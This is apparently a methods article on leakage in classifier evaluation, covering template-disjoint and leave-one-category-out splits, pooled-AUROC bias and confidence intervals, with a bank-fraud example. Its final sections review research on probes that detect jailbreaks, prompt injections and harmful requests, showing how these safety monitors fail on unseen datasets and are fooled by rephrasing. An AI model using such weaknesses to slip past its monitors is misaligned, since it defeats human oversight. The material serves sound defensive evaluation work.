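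Much larger drops occur when the group leaves an obvious trace in every example. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) reports 97% accuracy on new pages from manuscripts the model had already seen and 54% on pages from unseen manuscripts. On image patches with no writing, the model still identified the script 73% of the time if it had seen other pages of the same manuscript, compared with 25% if it hadn't. It must have partly recognised the manuscript, much as a text classifier may recognise a template.

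### Why one large survey found almost no gap

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured many forms of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. In the most relevant comparison, a random split gave an AUROC only about 0.01 higher than a split that kept all rows about the same advertisement together. Taken alone, this result suggests that grouped splits are hardly worth the effort.

However, that comparison used only one of the datasets, on advertisement clicks. Roth lists this as a limitation and explains that most public datasets lose their identifier columns when someone uploads them. He expects larger effects in data that identify patients or customers, and leaves the question open for text.

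Text is likely to differ for two reasons. First, once the identifier is removed from a table, a classifier can recognise a row's group only if the other columns reveal it. In templated text, the frame is part of every example, so it can't be deleted like a column. Second, the same advertisement gets clicks from some people and not from others, so recognising it may not help much in predicting the next row's label, whereas a template can have the same label in all 50 of its fillings. When templates don't predict the label, random and grouped scores should agree in text as well, as they do for Goel and colleagues' error-detection probe.

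Roth also copied test rows into the training data. This raised a decision tree's AUROC more than that of logistic regression, a linear classifier, and the difference between their gains grew from 0.011 when 5% of rows were duplicates to 0.064 at 30%. Linear probes may still be vulnerable to template leakage, because they can exploit a template's fixed phrases without memorising individual notes.

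### Few templates make an uncertain test

Keeping templates together makes the test set effectively much smaller. In *FormStruct-Bench*, Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027) test how well models recover the structure of forms from images. They made 100 filled-in forms from each of 70 templates and put 49 templates in training, 10 in validation and 11 in the test set. The test set has 1,100 images, but each template accounts for 9.09% of it, so moving one template changes a subject area's share by 9.09 percentage points.

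As a result, the test set doesn't closely resemble the training set. Government and immigration forms make up 26.53% of the training templates and none of the test templates. Finance, banking and utilities forms make up 12.24% of the training templates and 36.36% of the test templates. The training forms have one to eight regions, while the test forms have only four to six. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the kinds of form in the test set.

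The score is also less certain than you would expect from 1,100 examples. If a classifier's true accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 11 random templates has a standard error of 10/√11, or about 3 points. Writing more templates would reduce this error, but generating more fillings would not. Rotating the folds, as with the bank notes, at least lets every template contribute to the result.

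### What a new template can still share with the old ones

A new template may reuse old slot fillers, so a customer name that occurs only in fraudulent notes can still help a detector identify fraud. *The Model's Tell* uses three test sets to separate the effect of new templates from that of new documents. The first combines familiar attack templates with documents from unseen collections, the second combines new attack templates with documents from familiar collections, and the third combines new templates with documents from unseen collections. A detector that does badly only on the second probably depends on the attack wording.

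The new template also belongs to a known category and will share much of that category's vocabulary. For example, it is hard to write about invoice redirection without mentioning a supplier and bank details. Suppose that in two of the four categories 80% of the notes are fraudulent, and in the other two 20% are. A classifier that recognises the category from such words and always predicts its more common label will be right on 80% of the notes in a template-disjoint test, without using the supplier's reply. This figure is the category equivalent of the template-only accuracy.

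The same author usually writes all the templates, so habits of phrasing carry over to the held-out ones. Results can change a lot when text comes from a new source. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of split with newly collected text on seven language tasks. In one task, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It removed 81% of a random guesser's errors on random splits and 71% on splits designed to make the test sentences as different as possible from the training sentences. On sentences from another collection of books, it removed only 45%.

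That is an extreme case, and some of the other tasks showed small differences. But even the deliberately difficult splits gave more optimistic results than the new text in four of the seven tasks. A template-disjoint score therefore probably overestimates performance on notes written by a different bank's staff.

*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a similar limit of the query split, which tests new queries only within a familiar subject area. Another group therefore proposed holding out whole databases from training.

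## Holding out a whole category: procedure and scoring

Leave-one-category-out testing goes further than a template-disjoint split and removes a whole category from training:

1. Record the category and the template of every example.
2. Choose one category and set all its examples aside as the test set.
3. Delete from the remaining data every example whose template also occurs in the test set.
4. Choose the classifier's settings, such as a probe's layer, by comparing scores within the remaining categories only.
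5. Train the classifier on the remaining categories with those settings, then score the test set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each category, and report every category's score as well as the mean.

In symbols,

$$S_c = M(f_{-c},\, D_c), \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} S_c$$

where $D_c$ is the set of examples in category $c$, $f_{-c}$ is the classifier trained without them, $M$ is a measure such as AUROC, and $C$ is the number of categories.

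The bank notes need four rounds. In the round for invoice redirection, the classifier trains on 900 notes about romance scams, mule accounts and account takeovers, which come from 18 templates. The test set is the 300 invoice notes.

Suppose most invoice notes are fraudulent. In a template-disjoint test, the classifier can learn from five invoice templates that "bank details" goes with fraud, then apply this to the sixth. If all six templates are held out, it has no examples to learn the link from. What it learned about logins from the account takeover notes doesn't help either, because invoice notes don't mention logins. A cue that occurs only in one category's templates therefore can't help on a category held out of training. This argument is a little weaker for probes than for classifiers that count words, since a language model's hidden states for "bank details" may resemble those for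 a similar phrase in another category. It also doesn't apply to cues that all the categories share, such as the opening "Alert raised on".

The right test depends on how the bank will use the classifier. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises researchers to decide first what will be new when the model is used, and to hold out that unit. If the bank expects only new notes about familiar kinds of fraud, a template-disjoint test may be enough.

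### Origins in image recognition

The method comes from research on domain generalization, in which a classifier learns one task from data collected under several sets of conditions, called domains, and must then do the task in a new domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) traces the problem to a 2011 paper and compares nine training methods on seven image datasets. One of these datasets, PACS, shows the same kinds of object in art, cartoons, photos and sketches. A classifier trains on three of these domains and is scored on the fourth.

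With ordinary training, which minimises errors over all the training domains together, accuracy on PACS was 97.8% for photos and 78.0% for cartoons. The mean over the four domains was 85.7%, which is not close to either figure. None of the eight specialised training methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average across the seven datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also describe using leave-one-domain-out cross-validation to choose a model's settings. They point out that this method assumes the training and test domains come from a common "meta-distribution", a population of possible domains. For the bank notes, that would be a population of fraud types from which the designer drew four at random. In practice, a designer picks types that are well known or easy to write about, so the mean score may not predict performance on a fraud type that nobody has described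 yet.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the procedure to linear probes that detect malicious prompts. He held out whole source datasets instead of categories (leave-one-dataset-out testing) but otherwise used the same formula. The next section gives his results.

### Negatives for every category

A category that contains only fraudulent notes has no AUROC, and its accuracy is just the recall, the share of fraudulent notes that the classifier flags. In a category with only innocent notes, accuracy is the specificity, the share of innocent notes that the classifier lets through. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and zero specificity, so neither figure means much alone. Of the 17 test sets in Fomin's evaluation, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones.

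Each category needs innocent notes written from its own templates. If every category shared one set of innocent notes, the templates for that set would be in the training data in every round. A classifier could learn to recognise them, call everything else fraud, and get a perfect score on a new category without using the evidence. Deleting the shared templates from training, as step 3 requires, would leave no innocent notes to train on.

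Paudel and Stringhini (2025), in *LOKI*, did something similar with real websites. To train a classifier that recognises scam sites, they wanted legitimate sites in the same lines of business as the scams. They looked up 1,663 scam sites on Trustpilot, a consumer review platform, and found profiles for 592, in 292 business categories. They then took up to 40 of the highest-ranked businesses from each category, which gave 9,800 legitimate sites.

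This stops the classifier from treating a whole line of business as a sign of fraud. But the match is imperfect. Almost two thirds of the scam sites had no profile, so they didn't affect which categories were chosen. Trustpilot's ranking also requires at least 25 verified reviews in the past year, so the legitimate sites are probably better established than the scam sites. A classifier could partly rely on that difference in every category.

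### Templates that several categories use

Some templates suit more than one category. "{CUSTOMER} sent {AMOUNT} to an account opened {NUMBER} days earlier" could describe a redirected invoice or a payment to a mule. If the mule account notes keep this template in training when the invoice category is held out, part of the test set has wording the model has already seen.

One can delete the template from the training data, as in step 3, or merge the two categories and hold them out together. Fomin merged two datasets of password-extraction attempts because both begin with the same system prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model). Merging suits categories that share most of their templates. If they share only one or two, deletion is better because it doesn't reduce the number of test categories.

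Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem in Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each domain. In the usual version, every domain uses the same 1,000 digits. They divided the digits among the domains instead, because they believe that using the same ones for training and testing "amounts to leaking test data".

### Choosing settings without the held-out category

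A researcher must choose a probe's layer, the strength of its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the threshold above which a note counts as fraud. If the researcher tries many settings and keeps the one that does best on the held-out category, the score is too high, because part of that setting's advantage is luck.

The stricter approach repeats the procedure inside the training data. In the invoice round, three categories remain. For each setting, the researcher trains on two of them, tests on the third, and rotates. The best setting on average then goes into a final probe trained on all three. With $C$ categories and $m$ settings, the number of probes to train is

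$$C\,[(C-1)\,m + 1]$$

For four categories, 32 layers and five regularisation strengths, that is 4 × (3 × 160 + 1) = 1,924 training runs. This is usually practical for linear probes, which train quickly, but usually not for fine-tuning a language model.

The choice of layer and token position can matter a lot. Fomin tried seven combinations in Llama-3.1-8B, and average accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. For his main results on that model, he used the final layer by default, which scored 81.8%. For the other three models in his main comparison, he picked the layer and position by accuracy on the held-out datasets, so their scores may be slightly too high.

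The inner rounds may not need to hold out categories too. With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got an average test accuracy of 67.0% when they chose settings on spare images from the training domains, and 63.8% when they used leave-one-domain-out. Choosing settings on the test domain gave 68.9%, which they don't accept as a valid benchmark result. Most of the gap between 67.0% and 63.8% comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. On the other six datasets, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. For bank notes, spare templates from the training categories might therefore work about as well as spare categories, and they need fewer training runs.

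### Comparing three scores

A classifier can do worse on a held-out category simply because it was trained on less data. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) used artificial data and found that cross-validation estimated a considerably lower AUROC than a model trained on the full sample achieved on new data. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the cross-validation estimate with the AUROC of models trained on 90% of the sample.

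For the bank notes, the random, template-disjoint and leave-one-category-out training sets are similar in size, but they contain 24, 20 and 18 templates respectively, and the number of templates may matter more. One can equalise both notes and templates by using 25 notes from each template for training and keeping the other 25 for testing. To test on three of the six invoice templates, the training data would then be:

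| Test | Invoice templates in training | Other templates in training | Training notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 6 | 12 | 450 |
| Template-disjoint | 3 | 15 | 450 |
| Leave-one-category-out | 0 | 18 | 450 |

The test set is the same 75 notes each time. The researcher then swaps the two halves of the invoice templates, averages the results, and does the same for the other categories.

Suppose the AUROCs for invoice redirection are 0.98 on the random split, 0.91 on the template-disjoint split and 0.76 with the category held out. The drop from 0.98 to 0.91 is the cost of new wording. The further drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is the added cost of a new kind of case. Different patterns suggest different explanations:

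| Random | Template-disjoint | Held-out category | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.58 | The classifier mostly recognises templates |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | It relies on something specific to the category |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | It relies on something all the categories have in common |

A feature specific to one category may be valid evidence rather than a shortcut. For example, a classifier that correctly uses suppliers' replies in invoice notes may have learned little about customers' statements in account takeover notes. Similarly, a feature shared by all categories could be valid evidence or a stock phrase.

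All three scores should be AUROCs within a single category. In the earlier example, two categories are 80% fraudulent and two are 20% fraudulent. A classifier that recognises only the category gets an AUROC of 0.80 on a template-disjoint test that mixes all four, but exactly 0.5 within each category. Comparing the mixed score with the score for one held-out category would therefore overstate the drop in AUROC on a new kind of case by 0.30.

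### Why pooled scores mislead

Instead of calculating one AUROC for each category and averaging, a researcher might put all the held-out scores in one list and calculate a single AUROC. This is pooling. Suppose two rounds, A and B, each have one fraudulent and one innocent note:

| Round | Fraudulent note | Innocent note |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Within each round the fraudulent note scores higher, so both AUROCs are 1.0. Pooling gives four pairs. The fraudulent note from B scores below the innocent note from A, so only three pairs are in the right order and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

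The scores in A and B come from different classifiers, since each round has its own training data. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, explain that many classifiers add a constant to every score, such as the $b$ in a linear probe. Within one round, the constant shifts all the scores equally and can't affect the order of the notes. It can differ between rounds, so a ranking of the pooled scores can reflect differences in the constants as well as in the notes. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) makes a similar point about precision-recall curves, which also depend on how examples rank. Merging predictions across folds assumes that the models are calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.6 represents the same probability in each.

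Despite the AUROC of 1.0, no single threshold works for both A and B. A threshold of 0.55 works for A and one of 0.25 works for B, but at 0.4 the bank would miss the fraud in B and wrongly flag the innocent note in A. In Fomin's evaluation, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the held-out dataset. Anyone who plans to use one fixed threshold should therefore report recall and specificity at that threshold for each category, alongside the AUROC.

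These figures can't show whether the best threshold changes because the categories differ or because the classifiers do. One way to find out is to hold out two categories at a time and score both with the same classifier. Any difference between their best thresholds then comes from the categories.

Averaging gives tiny folds as much weight as large ones. *Validating the Validation*, a 2019 reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of molecules, gives an example with AUROCs of 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56 on three folds. The fold with 0.00 had two active molecules and one inactive one, so its AUROC could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and random guessing on it has a standard deviation of 0.41. Including this fold lowers the mean from 0.63 to 0.42. The bank notes have 300 examples in each category, but a category with a handful of negatives would cause the same problem.

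With large, balanced folds, the two methods often agree. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, a 2026 study of classifiers for eye movements, reports both for 565 comparisons. The two results differed by a median of 0.002 and by at most 0.051. But with unbalanced folds, the pooled AUROC averaged 0.41 when the researchers shuffled the labels for native and non-native readers, although shuffled labels should give 0.5.

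### Distributional bias

Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, yet the average can fall below 0.5. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) explain how this happens in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each test set is a single example. If that example is positive, the training set has one fewer positive, so its share of positives is $1/(N-1)$ lower than if the example were negative, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. The test label can therefore be inferred from the share of positives in the training set.

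A useless program that outputs the negative of the average training label would get a pooled AUROC of 1. Real classifiers tend to get a pooled AUROC that is too low instead. When they find no useful pattern, their scores stay close to the share of positives in the training data, so a positive test example gets a slightly lower score than a negative one. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23.

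The bias shrinks as random folds get larger. When Austin and colleagues left out 100 examples at a time from datasets of about 250 to 300, the useless program's AUROC fell to about 0.55. But categories aren't random samples, so holding out a large one with an unusual fraud rate still shifts the training average a lot.

In the earlier example, two categories are 80% fraud and two are 20%. When an 80% category is held out, the other three average 40% fraud. When a 20% category is held out, they average 60%. A classifier that always outputs the training average therefore gives 0.4 to every note in the 80% categories and 0.6 to every note in the 20% categories. A fraudulent note outranks an innocent one in 4% of pooled pairs and ties in 32%, so the pooled AUROC is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is also 20%. Within each category, all notes tie and the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be for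 a classifier that has learned nothing.

The bias therefore matters when the categories have different fraud rates and the researcher pools the scores or applies a fixed threshold. It doesn't affect an AUROC calculated within one category, because the training average is the same for every note in that category. If every category is half fraudulent, the training average is the same whichever category is held out, so the bias disappears.

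When the categories can't be balanced, the training sets can be balanced instead. For each positive test example, Austin and colleagues removed a random negative from training, and for each negative test example, a random positive. On 49 public datasets this raised logistic regression's median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. For the bank notes, it is simpler to sample equal numbers of fraudulent and innocent notes from the training categories in every round. Fomin gives the two classes equal total weight in training, which should have much the same effect. Austin and colleagues advise against standardising the scores after training, because doing so gave some classifiers an AUROC well above 0.5 on random labels.

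The bias can also distort the choice of settings. Strong regularisation pushes scores towards the training average, so pooling makes strong regularisation look worse than it is. On random data, Austin and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0 with strong regularisation and 0.48 with the weakest. Someone who chose by pooled AUROC would pick weak regularisation for no good reason. Step 4 of the procedure should therefore compare settings by their AUROC within each category.

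### Uncertainty with few categories

Suppose a dataset has six categories, and their AUROCs have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the six were independent draws from a population of categories, a 95% confidence interval for the population mean would be

$$0.85 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.85 \pm 0.16$$

or about 0.69 to 1.01. The upper end is impossible, since an AUROC can't exceed 1, which is a sign that six scores are too few for this formula. The lower end would be a mediocre result. With only four categories, as in the bank notes, the same mean and standard deviation give 0.61 to 1.09.

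As with templates, generating more notes for each category would hardly help if the spread comes from real differences between the categories.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. With six categories, any two rounds share four of their five training categories, so their scores aren't independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that the usual estimate of variance is too small for this reason. Roth measured the effect on up to 1,850 tabular datasets. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 55% of the time, and were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Widening the interval for the six categories by that factor would make it run from 0.58 to 1.12. Roth's figure comes from ordinary cross-validation, so the right factor for holding out whole categories could be larger or smaller.

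There is no general correction. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all kinds of data. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) derives intervals that become exact as the dataset grows, provided the learning method is stable. Relying on those intervals here would be risky because there are only six categories, and removing one can change a classifier considerably.

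Listing the score for each category is more informative than giving only the mean and interval. Five categories at 0.91 and one at 0.55 have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Six categories spread fairly evenly from 0.65 to 1 have about the same mean and standard deviation. In the first case, the classifier works on five kinds of fraud and is close to guessing on the sixth, but the mean and interval would not show this.

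### When categories overlap

The test also assumes that the held-out category is really new. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) examines this assumption for programs that decide whether two texts have the same author. Researchers often test these programs on unseen topics so that a program can't succeed by matching subject matter instead of style. The data often comes from fan fiction, where a story's topic is the film, book or series it is based on. "X-Men: Evolution" and "X-Men: The Movie" therefore count as different topics, and a split by topic can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Sawatphol and colleagues call this topic leakage.

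To reduce it, they select topics that are unlike each other. They turn every text into a vector with a language model and average the vectors within each topic. They start with the topic that is least similar to the rest on average. At each step they add the topic with the lowest value of

$$\ell_i = \text{mean}(S_i) \times \max(S_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of cosine similarities between topic $i$ and the topics already selected. The maximum matters because a topic could have one near-twin and still be unlike the others on average.

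They compared 70 topics selected this way with five random samples of 70 topics, and tested five programs on each set. One was a deliberately poor program that masks the most common words and so relies mainly on subject matter. Its overall score, an average of four measures, was 0.874 on the random topics and 0.852 on the dissimilar ones. A program that compares short sequences of characters scored 0.927 and 0.926, respectively.

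This drop is what we would expect if topic overlap helps programs that rely on subject matter, but the evidence is modest. The score of a neural network that wasn't designed to rely on topics fell by about as much, from 0.671 to 0.648, although its scores varied far more between folds. A score of 0.852 is also still high for a program that should fail on new topics. This may be because the selected topics still overlap (the most similar training and test topics had a similarity of 0.87), or because an author's choice of subject words carries over from one topic to another.

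The benefit was clearer in the program rankings. Sawatphol and colleagues ranked all five programs on each fold and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.92 for dissimilar topics and 0.86 for random ones. Overlap can therefore affect which program looks best, even when it changes the scores only slightly.

Categories of fraud overlap. A romance scammer may ask the victim to receive money and pass it on, which makes the victim a money mule. If the romance notes describe such transfers, a classifier trained on them has already seen something like a mule account case, even when the mule account category is held out. Its score on mule accounts would then be too high an estimate of how well it detects a new kind of fraud.

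Sawatphol and colleagues had about 4,000 topics, so they could discard most of them. When they instead merged each unselected topic with its nearest neighbour, the rankings agreed slightly less well (0.89 compared with 0.92). A dataset with four categories can't lose many, so it is more practical to leave the romance notes about passing money on out of the mule account round, or to hold out both categories together, though that leaves three scores and an even wider confidence interval.

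## Detectors of malicious prompts and scams tested on unseen categories

A detector of malicious prompts decides whether text sent to a language model is an attack. Researchers often report an AUROC above 0.99 for such detectors, but they usually test on prompts from the same datasets they trained on. Fomin tested detectors on datasets that were not used to train them. His benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are open requests for harmful help. Others are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model break its safety rules, or prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's instructions and are often placed inside an email or document. The rest are attempts to extract a password. The benign prompts include office emails from the company Enron and everyday questions.

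Only some of these datasets are templated. The password-extraction attempts in Mosscap share one system prompt. InjecAgent puts each injected instruction into a fixed sequence of a user's request, a call to an outside tool and the tool's reply. The Enron emails have no template, but their style and formatting can reveal their source much as a template would.

A prompt's source dataset is a strong predictor of its label. By my arithmetic, a lookup classifier using only the source dataset would be right on about 90% of the benchmark, compared with 53% for always answering "benign". The lookup accuracy is so high because 61% of the prompts come from datasets with only one class.

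The source dataset is also easy to recognise. A linear classifier identified the right dataset from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when Fomin first broke the hidden states down into simpler features. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

### One dataset held out

Fomin trained linear probes on four models and compared ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

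| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22.

These AUROCs are pooled, so part of the gap may come from mixing the scores of 17 different probes. Results for single datasets avoid that problem. On the six datasets with official test sets, the Llama probe's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points higher when its training data included the same dataset. The difference was smallest for SafeGuard (97.9% with the dataset in training and 96.7% without) and largest for Jayavibhav (94.5% and 69.1%), both of which mix attacks with benign prompts.

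One-class datasets don't account for the whole gap either, since the gap in accuracy still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes. Fomin left a sixth, BIPIA, out of this average because 95% of its prompts are malicious. BIPIA's attacks are instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. When BIPIA was held out, the AUROC within it was only 0.655, which neither pooling nor a badly placed threshold can explain.

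The results also depend heavily on the model. The probe on Llama flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without having trained on them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model flagged none.

### A whole kind of attack held out

Fomin then held out entire categories on Llama-3.1-8B. Indirect injection here means instructions hidden in material that the model processes.

| Category | Datasets | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
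|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2 | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 2 | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | 3 | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign | 5 | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The examples in the first three rows are all or nearly all malicious, so accuracy there is essentially recall. The middle column differs by up to five points from the averages I calculated from Fomin's main results, so drops of a point or less mean little.

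The drop for harmful requests is far too large to dismiss in this way. The category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar hidden states. When Fomin held out only one of them, the probe could still learn from the other. With both held out, it had no closely similar dataset to learn from. The two datasets have 520 and 400 prompts, so a few hundred similar examples in a training set of about 100,000 seem to have made a 26.5-point difference. Recall alone doesn't show whether the probe stopped ranking harmful requests above benign ones or still did so but scored them below the threshold.

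The tiny drop for jailbreaks may not show how well the probe detects an unseen category, because it had apparently already trained on other jailbreaks. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks, but Fomin classes them as mixed datasets, so they apparently stayed in training.

The results are better for benign prompts. With all five benign datasets held out, the training data still had about 15,000 benign prompts from the mixed datasets, and the probe correctly passed 90.5% of the prompts in the five. It can therefore pass most prompts from a benign source it hasn't seen. The rate was higher, at 94.2%, when only one dataset was held out at a time, but some of the difference may come from duplicates. The benign datasets share identical prompts, so copies of a held-out prompt can remain in training unless all five datasets are held out.

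LLMail, a set of attacks written as emails, scored 9.9 points higher when the rest of its category, BIPIA and InjecAgent, was held out of training along with it. Fomin suggests that removing them reduced a confounding signal, but he doesn't report a test of this. I would have guessed the opposite, since BIPIA contains malicious emails and the Enron emails that remain are all benign. LLMail's score is also unstable in general, falling from 71% to 29% when Fomin took the hidden state from a token four places later.

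### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see which features a classifier had picked up from a particular dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For Llama, the list has 131,072 entries, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each entry, or feature, responds to one recognisable thing, such as role-play.

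He trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The coefficient retention of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight with all the datasets in training and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 1.7 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is left out. The ratios are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.15, so $r_j$ is 0.15. The feature owes most of its weight to the third dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

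By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The Llama count falls to 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 28 with 0.7. Three attack-only datasets accounted for 11 of the 14 Llama shortcuts. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked useful to anyone who checked only how often each feature was active in the two classes.

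I would be careful with the word "shortcut" here, because a feature tied to one group of examples may be valid evidence, as with the suppliers' replies in the bank notes. For instance, a feature that detects requests for a password may have low retention just because nearly all such requests are in Mosscap.

When Fomin removed all the flagged features, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets. He attributes the small drop to other features carrying the same information. That would fit Verma's news corpus, where deleting the agency's name barely lowered the score, but the flagged features may also never have mattered much.

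### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried seven ways to improve accuracy on held-out datasets. He ran the last one in this table on Gemma and the others on Llama:

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the network when a second classifier can recognise the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
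| Weight it by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give the attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

None of them closed the gap. The first method's results were unstable across random seeds. Class balancing could do little because the original probes already weighted the two classes equally overall. Fomin notes that he didn't tune the methods exhaustively.

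Removing directions is the most informative of the seven. Removing the directions that identify datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss comes from the specific directions removed. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks.

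Every Mosscap prompt in this benchmark is malicious, so the data fit both "looks like Mosscap" and "asks for the password" as rules a probe could learn. It may therefore be impossible to separate the two completely. Reweighting the prompts doesn't change that, but adding harmless prompts with the Mosscap system prompt would.

### A replication with 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) mainly studies how typing errors affect probes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, about three ordinary typos per message lowered a linear probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. The paper also repeats the leave-one-dataset-out test on Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. This is not an independent replication, because Fomin is an author of both studies and the 29 datasets include all 18 from his earlier one. It does add 11 datasets and compare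 five probe designs, from a linear probe on a single token to small neural networks that combine every token in the message.

Overall accuracy on held-out datasets differed little between designs, ranging from 77.5% to 82.1%. Accuracy depended far more on which dataset was held out, and the linear probe's ranged from 0.4% to 100%. Three datasets of conversations in which a model uses outside tools show how accuracy can vary this much. MultiMax, one of the neural networks, picks out the strongest signals among the tokens.

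| Held-out dataset | Content | Linear probe | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks only | 100.0% | 6.6% |
| xLAM | Benign only | 7.3% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT | Benign only | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The linear probe scores perfectly on InjecAgent, but it also flags nearly all the benign tool conversations, so it may be treating tool use as a sign of attack. MultiMax does almost the opposite on the first two datasets, though its failure on APIGen-MT shows that it doesn't treat all tool use as harmless. Of the 29 held-out datasets, 22 contain only one class, so most of the individual scores are ambiguous in the same way.

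On the seven datasets with both benign prompts and attacks, the linear probe's average AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.998 in cross-validation. When David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset so that it wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, the probe detected 38.9% of attacks on average, down from 97.4% in cross-validation. A badly placed threshold can't explain this drop, because each dataset had its own threshold.

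On these seven datasets, pooling the scores lowered the linear probe's AUROC only from 0.814 to 0.796, but lowered one neural network's from 0.844 to 0.747. Pooling therefore probably explains little of Fomin's gap for linear probes, although his pooled figures also include the one-class datasets.

### Harmless prompts in the form of attacks

Tests on held-out datasets show that probes fail on new sources, but not what the probes rely on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by changing the prompts. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of seven models, using one benign and one malicious dataset for each classifier. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was at least 98.8% in their main comparison.

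The classifiers missed most attacks from unseen datasets. They flagged 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench, while correctly passing 79% to 95% of the benign dataset Dolly. Fomin's Llama probe flagged more, 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench, perhaps because it was trained on many datasets. Using a larger language model didn't consistently help. With one of the two training sets, the classifier built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged 0.5% of HarmBench, compared with 7.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

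In the most direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The classifiers had flagged nearly all the originals, but they also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless copies. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless copies of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the classifiers classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

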